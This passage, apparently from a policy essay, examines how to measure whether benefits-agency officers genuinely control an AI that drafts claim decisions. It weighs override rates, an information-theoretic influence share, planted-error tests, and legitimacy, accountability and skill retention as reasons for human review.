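A high override rate is not reassuring either. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, describes a trial in which judges followed a risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time. The other 30% may include both good and bad overrides. The professionals in the Commission's experiment departed from the AI's advice in 45% of cases and still failed to counter its bias.

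The override rate becomes more useful if an auditor independently estimates how often the AI is wrong. Suppose she finds errors in 5% of a random sample of the AI's drafts, while the officers change only 1% of drafts. Even if every change was a correction, at least four-fifths of the errors got through. But an agency that knows regulators are watching the rate can raise it by telling each officer to change a few drafts a week.

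### How much of the outcome the reviewer explains

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, offer a more exact measure of a person's influence. They ask how much uncertainty about the final outcome remains once the AI's output is known. If *Y* is the AI's output and *Z* is the outcome, the human share is

H(*Z*|*Y*) / H(*Z*).

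H is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. It is the sum of −*p* × log₂ *p* over all possible results, where *p* is the probability of each result. An even split between refusals and grants has an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum for two possible results.

Suppose the AI drafts as many refusals as grants, and the officers reverse 2% of each. Someone who knows only that half of all claims end in refusal faces 1 bit of uncertainty about the next one. Once she sees the AI's draft, she can predict the result with 98% confidence. The remaining uncertainty is

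−0.02 × log₂ 0.02 − 0.98 × log₂ 0.98 ≈ 0.14 bits,

so the officers' share is about 0.14. If the AI refuses 30% of claims, and the officers change 2% of the refusals and none of the grants, their share drops to about 0.05.

An auditor can calculate the share from logs of the AI's drafts and the final decisions, without interviewing anyone. However, the officers can raise it to 0.47 by reversing a random 10% of the drafts, and to 1 by ignoring the drafts and tossing a coin. Officers who reversed every draft would score 0, because anyone who saw the draft could predict the result. The share measures how much the officers influence outcomes, but does not measure whether they use that influence well.

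A low score also doesn't prove that anyone was careless. Douer and Meyer modelled an operator who decides whether to fire at possible targets, using an automated classifier and her own information. They assumed that she behaves rationally and knows how good the classifier is. When she and the classifier were equally good at telling targets from other objects, her share was 40–60% if both were accurate and 60–80% if both were poor. Her share fell below 20% when the classifier was more than twice as good as she was, and was close to zero when it was more than three times as good. An ideal operator therefore loses influence as the classifier improves, because she is right to rely on it.

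The model also gives the same share to an operator who must approve each attack and one who can only veto it, if she has enough time. Many weapons policies, however, treat this distinction as important. Douer and Meyer conclude that simply demanding a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile".

### Planted errors

To measure judgement, an auditor needs cases whose answers she already knows. She can add drafts containing deliberate mistakes to an officer's ordinary work and count how many the officer corrects. Airports similarly insert images of fake weapons into X-rays of real luggage. Dratsch's experiment also planted errors, in 12 of 40 cases, which is far more often than real reviewers would meet them.

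Suppose one officer corrects 20 of 100 planted errors and another corrects 80. If the benefits agency's AI gets 240 claims a month wrong and officers read every file, officers like the first would leave 192 claimants a month with a wrong answer, and officers like the second would leave 48. With 100 test cases, the margin of error is about eight percentage points, so chance cannot explain the difference. With ten cases, it would be about 25 points, too wide to distinguish officers with similar correction rates.

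The auditor also has to count correct drafts that the officer wrongly changes. Otherwise an officer could get a perfect score by reversing every draft. The table compares five imaginary officers who all spend ten minutes on each file. It assumes that 2% of the AI's drafts are wrong and that refusals and grants are equally common.

| Officer | Override rate | Information measure | Planted errors caught | Correct drafts wrongly changed |
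|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waits, then signs everything | 0% | 0 | 0 of 100 | 0% |
| Changes 2% at random | 2% | 0.14 | About 2 of 100 | 2% |
| Skims the file | 0.8% | 0.07 | 20 of 100 | 0.4% |
| Reads carefully | 2% | 0.14 | 80 of 100 | 0.4% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 1 | About 50 of 100 | 50% |

An officer who reviews decisions carefully and one who changes 2% of them at random look identical on time spent, override rate and influence. Only a test with planted errors can distinguish them, because the careful officer will catch more of the errors.

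These tests are harder to run than they look in the table. An invented claimant might have no tax record, so officers could soon learn to spot the tests. An auditor can avoid this by taking a real claim whose answer is already settled, altering only the AI's draft, and making sure no letter goes out. She must also be confident about the right answer. Worledge and colleagues had three research assistants label each case and took the majority view, because pairs of them had disagreed about some requirements in as many as 12% of cases. The planted mistakes also have to resemble the AI's real ones, because an officer who notices a misplaced decimal point may still not notice that the AI left out a letter from the hospital.

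The agency should not run the test itself, because a manager who knows when the test is coming can reduce the caseload that week. Any penalty should fall on the agency, not the officer, because an officer with 84 seconds for each claim may miss 80 errors however careful she is. If each of the five officers who would review refusals under the model clause received 20 test cases a month, the tests would take about 17 of their combined 600 hours.

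A definition also has to specify what happens when reviewers fail. Walter (2023), in a policy brief on the EU's AI Act, argues that nobody should rely on human oversight if tests show that it fails to prevent harm. Green would require evidence before an agency uses an algorithm. The agency would have to justify in writing why it wants the algorithm and show that its proposed form of oversight works, and the public would have to review and approve the justification. Requiring evidence first is sensible for a new system, but software and caseloads change after approval, so the agency would need to repeat the tests.

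### When the AI is more accurate than its reviewer

Human review that helps claimants today can start to harm them as the AI improves. The officer in the table catches 80% of errors and wrongly changes 0.4% of correct drafts. If the AI gets 2% of 12,000 claims a month wrong, officers like her correct 192 of the 240 errors and introduce about 47 new ones, so 145 more claimants get the right answer. If the AI improves until only 0.2% of its drafts are wrong, the same officers correct about 19 of 24 errors and introduce about 48. Their skill hasn't changed, and they would score just as well on planted errors, but 29 more claimants a month now get a wrong answer than would without review.

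Review improves accuracy only if reviewers catch more errors than they introduce by changing correct drafts. For these officers, that requires an AI error rate above about 0.5%. The studies of judges suggest that many reviewers already lower accuracy, though *Man and machine* reports that a subset of judges did better than the algorithm. Douer and Meyer expect people who contribute little to lose motivation or to interfere more than they should, and think both would probably harm performance.

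The agency can avoid much of this loss by requiring a second officer, who does not know what the first one decided, to agree before anyone changes a draft. If the two officers' mistakes are independent, together they catch 64% of errors but wrongly change only 0.0016% of correct drafts. With the improved AI, they would correct about 15 errors a month and introduce a new one roughly every five months. The second officer needs to read only the 67 or so claims that the first wants to change. The assumption of independence is optimistic, because two officers with the same training may misread the same rule. And if the AI becomes accurate enough, the few remaining corrections will not justify having an officer read every file, so human control will need a justification other than accuracy.

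Legitimacy is one candidate. Green notes that public policies often have ambiguous or conflicting aims, and that people expect officials to respond to individual circumstances. There may be no correct answer to whether illness excuses a late claim until someone with the authority to decide has considered it. On this reply, the definition of control must give officers real discretion and require them to hear the claimant and write their reasons in their own words. An outsider could then compare those reasons with what the claimant said. Officers would not have to recheck the AI's arithmetic, and the reply has little bearing on claims that depend on a fixed income limit. Discretion also lets officers' prejudices back into decisions. *Man and machine* cites a study of sentencing in which a defendant's race, age and employment all helped predict when judges would depart from the algorithm's advice.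 The agency should therefore publish who is helped and who is harmed when its officers override the AI.

A second reply is that somebody must answer for a wrong refusal. Douer and Meyer warn that blaming someone who had almost no influence on the outcome can be unjust. Disciplining an officer for the AI's mistakes is hard to justify if her share of the outcome is 0.05. For accountability to support human control, the definition would have to name someone who could have prevented the error because she chooses the software, sets the caseload and can suspend the system. This will usually be a senior manager. An outside body would also need the power to demand the error figures from her and penalise her for them. Accountability of this kind does not require an officer to approve each claim.

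The case for retaining skill concerns instead what happens when the AI stops being better. A change in the law or a faulty update could suddenly make its drafts unreliable, and the agency would then need people who can decide claims without it. Green cites long-standing research which found that automating part of a task can erode people's skills and make the rest of the task harder. There is still little direct evidence about recent AI. *Investigating the Potential Effects of Medical AI Systems on Physician Autonomy*, a small interview study, cites a review that suggests reliance on medical AI could gradually reduce doctors' opportunities to practise diagnosis.

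For this purpose, the definition should require officers to decide some claims before they see the AI's draft. Two such claims a day, at ten minutes each, would take about 5% of an officer's time. When the officer's answer differs from the AI's, a second officer can settle it before the letter goes out, so the practice should reduce accuracy for claimants little, if at all. Auditors could also regularly compare the human answers with the AI's drafts. If the agency drops the practice because its AI rarely makes mistakes, it may have no one left who would notice if the AI began making more.
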